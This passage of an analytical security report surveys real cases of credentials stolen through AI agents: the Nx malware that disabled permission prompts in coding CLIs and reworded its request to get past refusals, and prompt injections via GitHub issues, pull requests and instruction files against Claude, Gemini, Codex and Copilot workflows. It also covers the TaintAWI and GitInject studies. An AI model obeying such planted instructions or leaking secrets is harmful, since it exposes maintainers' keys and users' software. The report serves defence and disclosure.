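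The most extreme disclosure came from a small model that its makers had deliberately left without the usual refusals. Kirk and Daly asked it only to fill in an enquiry form on a mock website, and it put its entire store of credentials in the email field. Nobody had tried to manipulate the model, so this was an accident rather than an attack. The incident is also weak evidence about refusal training, because a model that small may have misunderstood the form.

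Kirk and Daly don't report how many attempts they made in any of these tests, so the results show that such disclosures can happen but not how often. In the main test, they also chose conditions that favored the attacker. A conventional patch could not easily fix that case, because it depended on a stolen account and broad access to secrets. OSV (2026) records a related improvement in OpenClaw version 2026.4.23, which lets the agent change only a short list of its own settings, whereas earlier versions tried to list the forbidden changes. The new rule limits how a manipulated agent can change its own configuration, but it would not have stopped Okta's testers from getting the token.

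### Open control panels and stolen gateway tokens

In January 2026, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that anyone on the internet could reach. According to MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, the researcher obtained credentials for connected applications from OpenClaw's configuration file. By typing requests into the chat, the researcher also got the agent to use its skills and gained administrator rights inside its container, the isolated environment in which it ran.

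Kirk and Daly point out that this configuration file is unencrypted and that the agent can read it. If a control panel shows the file directly, a thief can take the keys without having to manipulate the model, and the chat only adds the ability to make the agent act. Owners can keep strangers out of such a panel by requiring a password or token for access to the OpenClaw gateway.

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that flaws in the gateway's connection settings may send its authentication token to a server an attacker controls. The attacker can then use the token to log in as an authorised user. Because OpenClaw closely ties gateway login to control over what the agent executes, one stolen token can give access to the other credentials the agent can reach.

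### The Nx compromise

The largest documented case in this class involved malware that gave orders to AI tools on developers' own computers. The malware spread through Nx, a set of tools for building software that is installed about six million times a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published infected versions of several Nx packages on npm. According to the project's own account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the attackers had exploited a flaw in a repository workflow to steal the token Nx used to publish its releases. The infected packages stayed online for about four hours.

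When a developer installed one, a script searched the computer for secrets and tried to use any AI tools it found there. It uploaded the results to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account, where anyone, including the attackers, could read them.

The AI tools' only role was to list files that might be sensitive. According to *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud-security company Wiz, the script itself collected environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens. It then looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, switched off their permission prompts and asked them for the list. It could switch off the prompts because it ran with the developer's rights, which include choosing the harness's settings. After that, only the models' refusals and a few remaining limits on file access could prevent the search.

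GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) counted 366 computers on which the malware targeted AI tools. Only 95 of them (26%) produced the requested list. GitGuardian attributed many of the failures to refusals, but Wiz's breakdown shows other causes too. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its runs failed because the harness confined it to the project folder. Other runs failed because the tool had no credit left or no valid login. Many runs searched only the Nx folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

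The wording also mattered. McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, found four versions of the request, which the attackers had published within about two hours, and ran each one on a Mac with the permission prompts switched off. He reports these success rates:

| Version of the request | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0% |
| Second | 50% | 100% |
| Third | 0% | 20% |
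| Fourth | 50% | 50% |

These tests were informal and had few runs. McCarty gives Gemini 50% for the fourth version, although it created the file in only two of five repeated runs. Folder restrictions caused some failures, so the table doesn't measure refusals alone. Still, Claude refused the first version every time and carried out the second, although both served the same theft. Wiz reports that the second version's change led to refusals among real victims, which conflicts with McCarty's result for Claude. Neither analysis supports a fixed refusal rate for these models.

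Even when the AI tools followed the instructions, they contributed few of the stolen secrets. Wiz found that the AI step extracted data in under a quarter of cases. In a sample of more than 20,000 files taken from 225 users, it found fewer than 100 different working secrets, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz puts the total number of working secrets leaked in the attack at over 2,000, and GitGuardian found more than 1,100. On either count, the files found by AI tools supplied less than a tenth of the total. An ordinary script read and sent most of the secrets, so most of the theft falls outside the definition of credential theft through a manipulated model.

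Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* concludes that the attackers could have done better by writing the search code in advance. They could then have tested it, and no model could have refused to run it. Using AI may have helped them avoid security software that looks for known malicious code, but the article suggests that the main attraction was novelty. This seems right for 2025, since a simple script can search for files by name.

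After the packages were removed, attackers used the stolen tokens to make private repositories public, at least 6,700 by Wiz's count and 10,767 by GitGuardian's. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens in Wiz's data still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub removed the repositories containing them. The figure fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk.

Nx has since stopped using long-lived tokens to publish on npm. Releases must now come from the project's own pipeline, and a person must approve each one with a second factor. These changes address the theft of the publishing token but do not protect an AI tool on a computer where malware is already running.

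### When a plain request is enough

A thief who impersonates an agent's owner needs a jailbreak only if the model would refuse the owner too. Showing owners their own token is not wrong in itself, so when the agent in Okta's Gmail test handed one over after a plain request, the attack consisted entirely of impersonation. In Okta's main test, the model was reluctant to post tokens in a chat even for their owner, so the testers had to use persuasion.

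One solution is for the model never to reveal a secret in a chat, whoever asks. A made-up example shows the cost. Suppose that thieves control one session in 10,000 and always ask for a token, while owners ask in one session in 100. The probability that a given request comes from a thief is

(0.0001 × 1) / (0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.01.

A model that refuses all such requests would turn away about 100 owners for every thief. Refusing may still be the better policy, because owners can open the password store themselves, while a stolen token can lead to large losses.

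Refusing is much less practical for everyday requests. Owners constantly ask an assistant to find or summarise emails, and one that refused would be of little use. If one of those emails contains a password, a thief in the owner's account can get it by making the same kind of request, which the model has no reason to refuse.

How much the agent adds to an attack depends on what the attacker already controls. Malware on a developer's computer can usually read the same files as the agent, so the AI tools were almost unnecessary in the Nx case. A stolen Telegram account would normally expose only messages and contacts, but if an agent like the one in Okta's test is connected to it, the thief also gets the owner's files and Keychain.

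## Issues and pull requests that make repository agents reveal secrets

An attacker with only a GitHub account has much more to gain from manipulating an agent than one whose malware already runs on a developer's laptop. Anyone with a free account can open an issue or a pull request in most public repositories, but only the maintainers and their automated jobs can use the keys needed to build and publish the code. If an agent in one of those jobs reads the attacker's text, an instruction planted there may make it reveal a key.

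### How an issue starts an agent

A repository's workflow file lists the events that start a job, the job's steps and the credentials it may use. When one of those events occurs, GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, starts a temporary computer called a runner, gives it the credentials and runs the steps. Maintainers of busy projects have added agents to these jobs to sort new issues, find duplicates and review pull requests. These agents often read issues before any person does and act without anyone approving each step.

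The job usually holds an API key for the model, which the agent needs to run. It also has a GitHub token for that run, and maintainers can limit the token's rights in the workflow file. Some jobs also hold cloud keys or long-lived publishing tokens. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that come from a fork, an outsider's copy of the repository. In *Comment And Control*, the security researcher Aonan Guan (2026) points out that some repositories use a trigger that makes the secrets available anyway.

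An attacker can read stolen secrets in the comments and edits that a repository agent makes as part of its work, since these are visible to anyone in a public repository. The job's log and summary page can also be public, and maintainers are less likely to look there.

Guan contrasts these attacks with text planted on a web page, which can't take effect until a user asks an agent to read the page. On GitHub, the attacker chooses when the attack happens by opening an issue, and can open another if the first attempt fails.

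The main safeguard is a check on who can start the agent. By default, only users with write access to the repository can start Anthropic's Claude Code action, a workflow component that runs Claude Code on GitHub. OpenAI's equivalent for Codex has the same default. Maintainers can turn the check off, and those who use the agent to sort issues have a reason to, since most bug reports come from people without write access.

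### PromptPwnd

Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, written for the security company Aikido in late 2025, describes this pattern. Its main example is the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, where a workflow used Gemini to sort incoming issues. The workflow copied each issue's title and body into the prompt. The job had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a GitHub token with write access.

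As a precaution, Google's developers passed outside text to the job in environment variables, which stops a shell from mistaking it for a command. This did not protect against prompt injection, because the model still read the text.

The workflow's settings listed only four shell commands for the agent, one to print text and three to view, edit and comment on issues. These were enough for a planted instruction in an issue to make the agent write the Gemini key and the GitHub token into that issue, where any visitor could have read them if the repository were public. Daelman ran the test in a private copy of the repository with test credentials, so no real key leaked. He thinks the cloud token could have leaked the same way but did not demonstrate it. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

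Daelman also tested the Claude Code action with the check on users switched off. He reports that an attacker could then almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token, even if the workflow did not copy the issue into the prompt and Claude fetched it with its own tools. He doesn't say how many attempts this is based on. OpenAI's action was harder to misuse, because an attack required the maintainers to have set two separate settings wrong.

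Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, says that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected. Daelman adds that only some of the workflows had confirmed attack paths and that some attacks required a collaborator's permissions. In his post, he calls the work both the first confirmed real-world demonstration and one of the first. The second claim is safer because Guan had privately reported a similar attack to Anthropic in October 2025.

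### Clinejection

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a workflow that used Claude to sort incoming issues. They switched off the check on users and gave Claude access to a shell. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of what followed, compares this setup to giving every GitHub user a shell.

The job did not seem to hold much worth stealing. Its GitHub token could edit issues but not change the code, and the only other secret was an Anthropic API key. Adnan Khan, in *Clinejection*, nevertheless found a route from an issue to Cline's publishing tokens:

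1. The attacker puts a planted instruction in the title of an issue, which the workflow copies into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude installs a software package chosen by the attacker, and the package runs the attacker's code on the runner.
3. The code plants altered files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the triage job shares with other workflows.
4. Cline's nightly release job loads the altered files and runs them. This job holds the tokens for publishing on npm and on two marketplaces for editor extensions.

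The model's role ends when it installs the package. The code that the package runs is never part of the model's input, so even a careful model could not have inspected it for signs of theft. A thief with the nightly tokens could also publish to all of Cline's users, not only those on nightly builds, because both marketplaces tie a token to the publisher rather than to one extension, and Cline used a single npm package for nightly and ordinary releases.

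Khan tested the planted instruction in a copy of the repository with his own API key. Claude Opus 4.5 followed it in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private channel and by email, followed up three times and got no substantive reply. He published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflows within 30 minutes.

Cline then began to replace its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed token. On 10 February an anonymous sender told Khan they had working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

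On 17 February somebody used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change apart from the version number was a script that installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant from the Okta tests, on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low because the installation did not start OpenClaw's gateway. The attacker could have used the same token to publish software that searched those computers for keys.

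The token was certainly stolen, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses the word "reportedly". *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* states more firmly that the attacker found Khan's public test before Khan published his findings, then used the issue workflow. Khan noticed that Cline's nightly job had failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February, leaving traces like those of his own public tool for altering caches. He calls the issue workflow the most obvious entry point but doesn't claim to know. A manipulated agent is therefore the most likely explanation. If the failures were part of the theft, the attacker already had the tokens when Khan published, and Cline's weeks of silence had not protected anyone.

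Cline no longer uses agents to sort issues and has removed the shared cache from workflows that hold publishing credentials. Like Nx, it has stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Staff must now test that an old credential no longer works instead of relying on a management page.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026, Guan published demonstration attacks on three widely used repository agents. He had found the first attack against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security flaws. He then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to try the same approach on agents from Google and GitHub.

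| Agent | Entry point | Credentials exposed | Return channel | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Anthropic API key, GitHub token | Review comment and job log | Blocked one command and revised the documentation; paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title of an issue and comments on it | Gemini API key | Public comment | Added cautionary instructions to the prompt; paid $1,337 |
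| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden text in an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub and Copilot tokens | File in a pull request | Called it a known limitation of the design; paid $500 |

The attack on Gemini combined prompt injection with a jailbreak, because the planted text also falsely claimed that sharing the key was allowed. Only the attack on Copilot needed a victim's help. A maintainer had to assign the issue to Copilot, and GitHub's normal display of the issue showed only a harmless request. The theft succeeded despite three safeguards that GitHub had put around the model: a filter that removed secrets from the agent's environment, a scan for secrets before any upload, and a firewall.

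The fixes are narrow. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's new instructions left Gemini's tools unchanged (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). He thinks Anthropic's reviewer is still vulnerable to the attack in principle, because Anthropic blocked one command instead of limiting the agent to the tools a review needs. However, he did not attempt a full attack after that fix.

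Anthropic rated the severity of the flaw in its pull request reviewer 9.4 out of 10, but the danger to a particular repository depends heavily on its settings. Under GitHub's default setting for forks, an outsider's pull request does not receive the repository's secrets, so an attacker can steal little through the reviewer.

### The Claude Code action's permission check

In *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), RyotaK of the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security showed that an outsider could also start an agent whose maintainers had left the check on users switched on. The check in the Claude Code action let through every GitHub App, a kind of automated account, whatever its permissions. Anyone can register an app and use it to open issues in public repositories where it isn't installed, but Anthropic's developers had apparently assumed that a repository's administrators would have installed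 any such app.

The action has two modes, and only the one that runs a fixed prompt was vulnerable to this. The other mode also checked that a human account had started the job.

Once the agent was running, an instruction planted in the issue could make it read the job's environment variables and write them back into the issue. The two most valuable variables let the job request a signed statement of its identity from GitHub, which Anthropic's server exchanges for a token that can change the repository's code and workflows. An attacker with those two values could do the same. Restricting the job's ordinary GitHub token would not have prevented this, because the stronger token came from Anthropic's server.

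The action's own repository ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached every project that used the altered version. RyotaK made a test commit to demonstrate the flaw and reports no criminal use of it. He reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by refusing apps by default.

RyotaK found a related problem in the example workflow that Anthropic offered for sorting issues. The example let any user start the agent. Anthropic's documentation called this setting a significant risk and advised using it only with very limited permissions, such as the right to edit issues. RyotaK argues that this right is already too much, because it covers other people's issues too. He describes an attack in two stages:

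- The attacker opens an issue that makes the sorting agent print its GitHub token in the job's public summary.
- When a trusted user later opens an issue that mentions Claude, the attacker uses the token to edit that issue before the main agent reads it.

The permission check passes because a trusted user opened the issue. The main agent then reads the attacker's text and can reveal the two values that lead to full control of the repository.

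Many projects had copied the example. Cline used the same setting, and RyotaK describes the Cline theft as criminal use of a similar misconfiguration. Between February and April, Anthropic and RyotaK went through several rounds of fixes and new bypasses. The agent now ignores issues and comments edited after the job was triggered, the public summary is off by default, and Claude Code removes secrets from the environment of programs it starts. RyotaK lists version 1.0.94 of the action as fixed. He still advises against letting outsiders start the agent, and says he has reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system.

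### Novee's findings

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own repositories and default configurations. He described the results in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* and demonstrated them at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Witts's *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (2026) says that Meged stole secrets from the vendors' repositories. Help Net Security reports more specifically that Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets. The systems were live, but Meged was working as a researcher and reported his findings.

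At Anthropic, the attacks came in through text that outsiders can post, such as a pull request description. Meged got the agent to run commands that the harness classified as safe and to publish their output. Anthropic fixed each flaw he reported, and he then found another. By the last round, he was recovering secrets without contacting a server of his own, writing anything to the repository, or leaving traces in the logs.

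That description closely matches CVE-2026-54316, a since-fixed flaw that let Claude Code fetch any page on Hugging Face without permission. A social-media post reproduced by the vulnerability tracker Intruder attributes the CVE to Novee. According to the CVE record, the agent fetched files from the attacker's Hugging Face page in a pattern that encoded the secret, and the attacker could read the secret from the site's download counter. When the record appeared on 23 June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation.

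Intruder shows two severity scores for this flaw, 6.0 (medium) and 9.1 (critical), from two versions of one scoring system. The higher score is based on the attacker being able to alter data as well as read it, although the record describes only a leak. A maintainer who sorts warnings by score could treat the flaw as urgent or leave it for later, depending on which score their software shows.

Google's advisory, OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), covers two flaws in Gemini CLI and has the maximum severity score of 10.0. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists the advisory as CVE-2026-12537. Google credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security.

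Because of one flaw, Gemini CLI ignored the details of the maintainers' list of permitted commands when it ran in a mode that approves tool calls automatically. A workflow that permitted one harmless command therefore permitted all commands. An attacker could plant an instruction in an issue to make the agent run any program on the runner, with access to any secrets the job held. Google had recommended a strict list for workflows in which an agent sorts issues from strangers.

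Attackers could exploit the other flaw without deceiving the model. In automated jobs, Gemini CLI trusted the project folder and loaded settings from it, so a stranger could submit a pull request with harmful settings that took effect before the model did anything. Under the three conditions for credential theft through a manipulated model, this is an ordinary configuration flaw. Google fixed both flaws in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of the GitHub action. The action normally fetches the newest Gemini CLI, but maintainers whose settings specify an older version need to update it themselves.

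Meged found that when several stages of a workflow in OpenAI's Codex share a folder, a later stage may trust files that an earlier, manipulated stage wrote. Codex's sandbox protects a list of locations, but the list did not include everything that mattered. Meged told Help Net Security that some vendors, which he did not name, had made meaningful improvements after his reports.

### Whether the fault lies in the handoffs or the model

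Meged argues that prompt injection "was just the delivery mechanism" in all these attacks and that the actual vulnerabilities lay in the harness. A harness approves a command because the command only reads data, and later publishes the agent's output by default. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they expose whatever the command read. Meged therefore wants the harness to check again whenever one stage uses another's result, for example before posting output, loading a file as settings or passing data to a tool with wider access.

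Cline's release job trusted files from a cache that a much less trusted job could write to. The Claude Code action checked who had opened an issue, but the agent read the text later, when someone else could have edited it. In both cases, checking the files or text again just before using them would have stopped the attack, even if the model was easily deceived.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* blames the model because it cannot reliably separate data from instructions. On this view, the handoffs were harmless until the model followed an outsider's instructions. Khan's test supports this view, since Claude followed the planted instruction every time he tried.

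The two explanations differ in which attacks a fix would stop. If models never followed planted instructions, PromptPwnd, Comment and Control, both of RyotaK's attacks and Khan's route into Cline would fail, but the flaw in how Gemini CLI trusted project folders would remain. If harnesses checked every handoff instead, the attacks through Cline's cache and the edited issue would fail. PromptPwnd would still be difficult to stop, because the agent had permission to edit the issue and the harness would have to recognise that the new text contained a key. GitHub's scan for secrets was a check of this kind, and Copilot's output got past it.

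So most of these attacks needed both faults, and "just the delivery mechanism" understates the model's part. Meged has a stronger case about what to repair, because a harness can make an action impossible, while nobody has shown how to make a model immune to planted text. But repairing harnesses one handoff at a time has limits, since he kept finding new channels after Anthropic closed the old ones. Removing the credential from the job would end the need to find and close each channel. If the agent can't work without a key, the maintainers can at least limit the key's permissions and lifespan.

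### Bounties without public advisories

Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid for the Comment and Control findings, but none of them published an advisory or requested a CVE number, the public identifier that security software uses to find known flaws. Guan said in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) that he knew some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version. Without an advisory, he said, "those users may never know they are vulnerable". Pinning is a common precaution against tampered updates, such as the one RyotaK feared, so careful maintainers may miss an unannounced fix.

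None of the three vendors answered Lyons's questions, but all three replied to Guan. Anthropic told him that its reviewer "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic's documentation advises maintainers to use the reviewer only on trusted pull requests and to require approval before a workflow runs for an outside contributor. GitHub at first closed the Copilot report as a known issue that posed no significant risk and that it could not reproduce. After Guan supplied evidence from Copilot's code, GitHub reopened the report, called the exposure an architectural limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions. Google accepted the report and credited the researchers.

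There is a reasonable argument for treating such findings differently from ordinary flaws. An advisory normally names a safe version, which could falsely reassure users because, as The Next Web notes, the available defences against prompt injection are only partial. The argument is weak for Anthropic's reviewer, because Anthropic did change the code and users of older versions lacked the change. It is stronger for Copilot, which runs on GitHub's infrastructure, so users have no old version to replace. They would still have benefited from a warning to check issues they had already assigned to it.

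The vendors do publish advisories when they consider the harness broken. Google published one on 24 April 2026, nine days after Lyons's article, and the record for Claude Code's Hugging Face flaw followed in June. Both describe an overly broad permission that a new version could correct.

Meged thinks Anthropic was right to pay him and doesn't accuse it of bad faith, but he objects that a separate bounty for each bypass suggests that each payment resolves the problem, even when the same weakness keeps returning. The bounties also don't clearly match the severity of the flaws. Anthropic paid Guan $100 for a flaw it rated 9.4 and RyotaK $4,800 for findings it rated 7.8. RyotaK considers even $4,800 too little to attract researchers to flaws that could spread through thousands of projects.

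## How many repository workflows are exposed, and what live tests show

PromptPwnd, Clinejection, and Comment and Control each involved only a few repositories, so they don't show how common the weakness is. Researchers have since scanned thousands of public workflow files for ways an outsider's text could reach a model, and have attacked agents in repositories set up for testing. The scans cover far more workflows than the live attacks do, but a live attack is needed to show whether a credential leaks.

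### Prompt-to-agent and prompt-to-script injection

In May 2026, the developers of TaintAWI, a program that scans workflow files, introduced the term "agentic workflow injection". A workflow has this flaw if an outsider can write text, such as the body of an issue, that reaches a model and can change what the workflow does. The developers describe two patterns of the flaw.

In prompt-to-agent injection, the text enters an agent's prompt and the agent misuses its own tools. Clinejection began this way, when Claude read an issue title and installed a package.

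In prompt-to-script injection, the model may have no tools. The workflow puts an outsider's text into a prompt and passes the model's answer to a later step, usually a script, which acts on it. The script treats the answer as trusted because it came from inside the workflow, even though the outsider may have controlled it.

GitHub's official template for summarising new issues had this flaw. It asked a model for a one-paragraph summary, then inserted the summary into the text of the command that posted it as a comment. A hostile issue could therefore lead the model to write a summary that the shell would partly run as a command. SQL injection exploits the same mistake, and GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026 in much the same way, by passing the summary separately from the command. The fix did not reach existing copies of the template, and TaintAWI found 93 workflows that still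 used the old version.

An example workflow published by Google had a different weakness. Gemini read a batch of issues and returned a list of issue numbers and labels, which a second job applied with write access. The job checked the labels but not whether the issue numbers belonged to the batch, so one hostile issue could change the labels on another. Google corrected the example, which more than 100 other workflows had copied or closely imitated. TaintAWI's developers count this as an exploitable flaw, but it allows only label changes, not credential theft.

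### How TaintAWI traces untrusted text

TaintAWI uses taint analysis, which marks data that an attacker can control as "tainted" and follows it through a program. It proceeds as follows:

1. It looks up each action (a reusable component of a workflow) in a catalogue. The catalogue lists which inputs become part of a prompt, which outputs the model writes, and whether the action can check who started it.
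2. It turns the workflow file into a graph, whose edges show where data can flow and which step can follow which.
3. It marks all text that outsiders can write as tainted, including issues, pull requests, comments, branch names and commit messages.
4. It spreads the taint. If *u* is tainted and data can flow from *u* to *v*, then *v* becomes tainted too.
5. It reports the workflow if tainted text reaches an agent's prompt, or if a tainted answer reaches a script that can do harm, unless a check keeps outsiders from starting the job.

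The fourth step needs a special rule for models, because nobody can work out in advance which parts of a prompt will affect the answer. If *A* is one use of an action, the rule is

*u* ∈ Prompt(*A*) and *u* tainted ⟹ every *v* ∈ Output(*A*) is tainted.

This rule deliberately overestimates the attacker's influence, and most of the findings depend on it. When the developers switched it off, TaintAWI found only 103 of the 496 cases they had confirmed, and none of the prompt-to-script cases.

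In the fifth step, TaintAWI counts only checks outside the model. It does not count a prompt instruction to ignore injections, because the model reads that instruction along with the attacker's text.

### What the scan found

The developers scanned 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. In 881 of them, an outsider's text had a route to a dangerous point, and in 362 of those an effective check blocked it. TaintAWI reported the other 519. The developers then reviewed every report by hand, judged 496 to be exploitable and dismissed 23 as false alarms. Other people had already reported 153 of the exploitable cases, which remained unfixed, and 343 were previously unknown. The precision, the share of reports that were correct, is

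496 / (496 + 23) ≈ 95.6%.

Nobody has a complete list of vulnerable workflows, so TaintAWI's recall, the share of all vulnerable workflows that it finds, is unknown. The tool correctly flagged 496 cases, so its recall would be 83% if it missed 100 and 33% if it missed 1,000. Its precision would be 95.6% either way, because precision doesn't count missed cases.

TaintAWI's developers checked for missed flaws by sampling 400 alerts that other scanners had raised and TaintAWI had not. They found 13 real flaws among them. This check cannot find flaws that all the scanners miss.

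Some of those flaws may be in workflows that pass the agent only an issue's number and leave it to fetch the text itself. TaintAWI tracks text that a workflow copies into a prompt, so it detects no tainted route in these cases. The developers recommend this arrangement as safer, provided the agent uses a restricted command. But Daelman found that the Claude Code action could leak a token even then if its check on users was off.

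The scan also covered only workflows that call a known action. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched more widely and found that maintainers increasingly start agents in other ways, such as through a shell command. Actions dedicated to a particular agent accounted for 73.9% of newly detected agent workflows in the second quarter of 2025 and 42.1% in the third quarter of 2026.

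The developers judged whether each case was "exploitable" by reading it, without attacking the repository. Of the 496 workflows, 391 could let an attacker change something on GitHub, such as a label or comment, and 307 could let them run a command or tool. The categories overlap, and the developers do not say how many workflows could leak a credential. The 307 are the most likely candidates, but their tokens may give an attacker little access. For example, the token in GitHub's summary template could edit issues and read the code but not change it.

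### Who can start the agents

Of the 1,033 actions that the developers analysed, only 21 offered an explicit check on who had started the job. This sounds worse than it is, because most workflows use a few popular actions. The Claude Code and Codex actions both have such a check, and they account for roughly three-quarters of the uses of the ten most popular actions. The counts for four of these actions show large differences:

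| Action | Built-in check on who started the job | Workflows using it | Confirmed as exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's Codex action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Google's Gemini CLI action | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| GitHub's AI inference action | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

The check is on by default, so it probably explains part of the difference. But many workflows that use GitHub's action are copies of the flawed template, and the figure for Claude Code may be too low because TaintAWI does not track text the agent itself fetches.

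Ogenrwot and colleagues examined safeguards in 9,265 agent workflows from active repositories in October 2026. Among workflows that start when someone posts an issue or comment, 85% restricted who could trigger them, but only 19% explicitly set the permissions of the job's GitHub token. Of the 327 workflows that used the trigger that can give secrets to pull requests from forks, only 55% restricted who could start them, leaving about 147 unrestricted. Ogenrwot and colleagues detected these restrictions automatically and caution that their labels are not definitive security assessments.

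Exposed workflows can stay exposed for a long time. TaintAWI's developers selected 187 of the previously unknown cases for disclosure, but 102 were in repositories with no private way to report a flaw. They formally reported the other 85 and had received 26 replies by publication. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases.

### How often attackers try

A workflow can be exposed without being under attack. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Of these, 19 were attempts to steal secrets from the agent.

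The attackers often chose their targets with some care. In 24 cases, the text addressed a type of agent that the project ran, and in nine it named the agent's tools or output fields, which an attacker would have learned by reading the workflow file. Nakibly and Babo also replayed the attacks offline against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. The replays tested the models' behaviour, so they don't show whether any original attack obtained a key.

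The number of attempts on GitHub is certainly higher than 43, because the search excluded instructions in plain view, such as the issue title in Clinejection, and used an incomplete archive of comments. Even so, the results suggest that attacks using hidden text were still rare in September 2026, when the main part of the search ended.

### Live attacks with GitInject

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such attacks work on GitHub's real systems. For each run, the team's software creates a public repository with a workflow, some code and the necessary secrets. It then opens a pull request or issue containing the attack, waits for GitHub to run the workflow, checks the outcome and deletes the repository. The team owned all the repositories and keys.

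GitInject usually measures success by checking the repository itself, for example for a token in a comment. A planted instruction cannot mislead this check. For attacks that try to make a reviewer overlook a flaw, a language model judged the review and the researchers inspected each verdict.

The team reports eleven attack scenarios. In five, the attacker tries to steal credentials; in four, to make an agent approve a flawed change; in one, to reveal the names of the owner's private repositories; and in one, to run up the owner's bill for the model. Not every scenario suited every agent, so the team tested 23 combinations of attack and workflow, across five workflows from four providers. Fifteen succeeded with at least one model.

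| Provider | Successful combinations, all attacks | Credential theft through an instruction file | Credential theft through the text of a pull request or issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 of 7 | Worked with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5; failed with Opus 4.7 | Failed with all three models |
| OpenAI | 5 of 5 | Worked with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5; failed with GPT-5.4 | Worked with GPT-4o mini; failed with GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 |
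| Google | 5 of 8 | Worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro | Failed with all three models |
| Cline | 2 of 3 | Not tested | Failed with GPT-4o mini |

The providers faced different sets of attacks, so the second column cannot be used to rank them. Only the attack that runs up the owner's bill worked against all four. It cost the owner $1.11 per pull request when Claude complied and $0.32 even when Claude refused.

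The team ran each attack five times with each model, and every attack either worked all five times or failed all five. Five failures are weak evidence of safety, because the 95% Wilson interval, which the team uses elsewhere, still allows a true success rate of up to about 43%.

In a further test of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, rewording the attacks made no difference. The team had another model write ten variants each of a token theft and an approval attack. All twenty worked when placed in an instruction file but failed when placed in a pull request description.

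### How an unmerged file gains the operator's authority

Coding agents load instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, when they work on a project. Maintainers use these files to explain how to test the code or which conventions to follow. An instruction file can also carry an attack on a developer's own machine, but a repository workflow lets an outsider supply the file without anyone having accepted it.

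The outsider opens a pull request that adds or changes the instruction file. To review the request, the workflow downloads the project as it would look after the merge, including the outsider's file. The harness loads the file from its usual place and gives it to the model as the project's own instructions, so the agent reviews the pull request under the outsider's rules.

The same text has much less effect in a pull request or issue than in a file. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed an instruction to reveal a credential when it was in an instruction file, but refused the identical instruction in a pull request description. When instructions to steal data or approve a flawed change were in the text of a pull request or issue, six of the nine main models refused all of them. Seven of the nine obeyed equivalent instructions in a file.

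Here the harness presents an outsider's text as the operator's, so a model that follows its operator's instructions has a reason to obey it. Training the model to distrust pull request descriptions does not solve this problem. The confusion that Ye and colleagues measured is different, because in their tests the models misjudged where a text came from.

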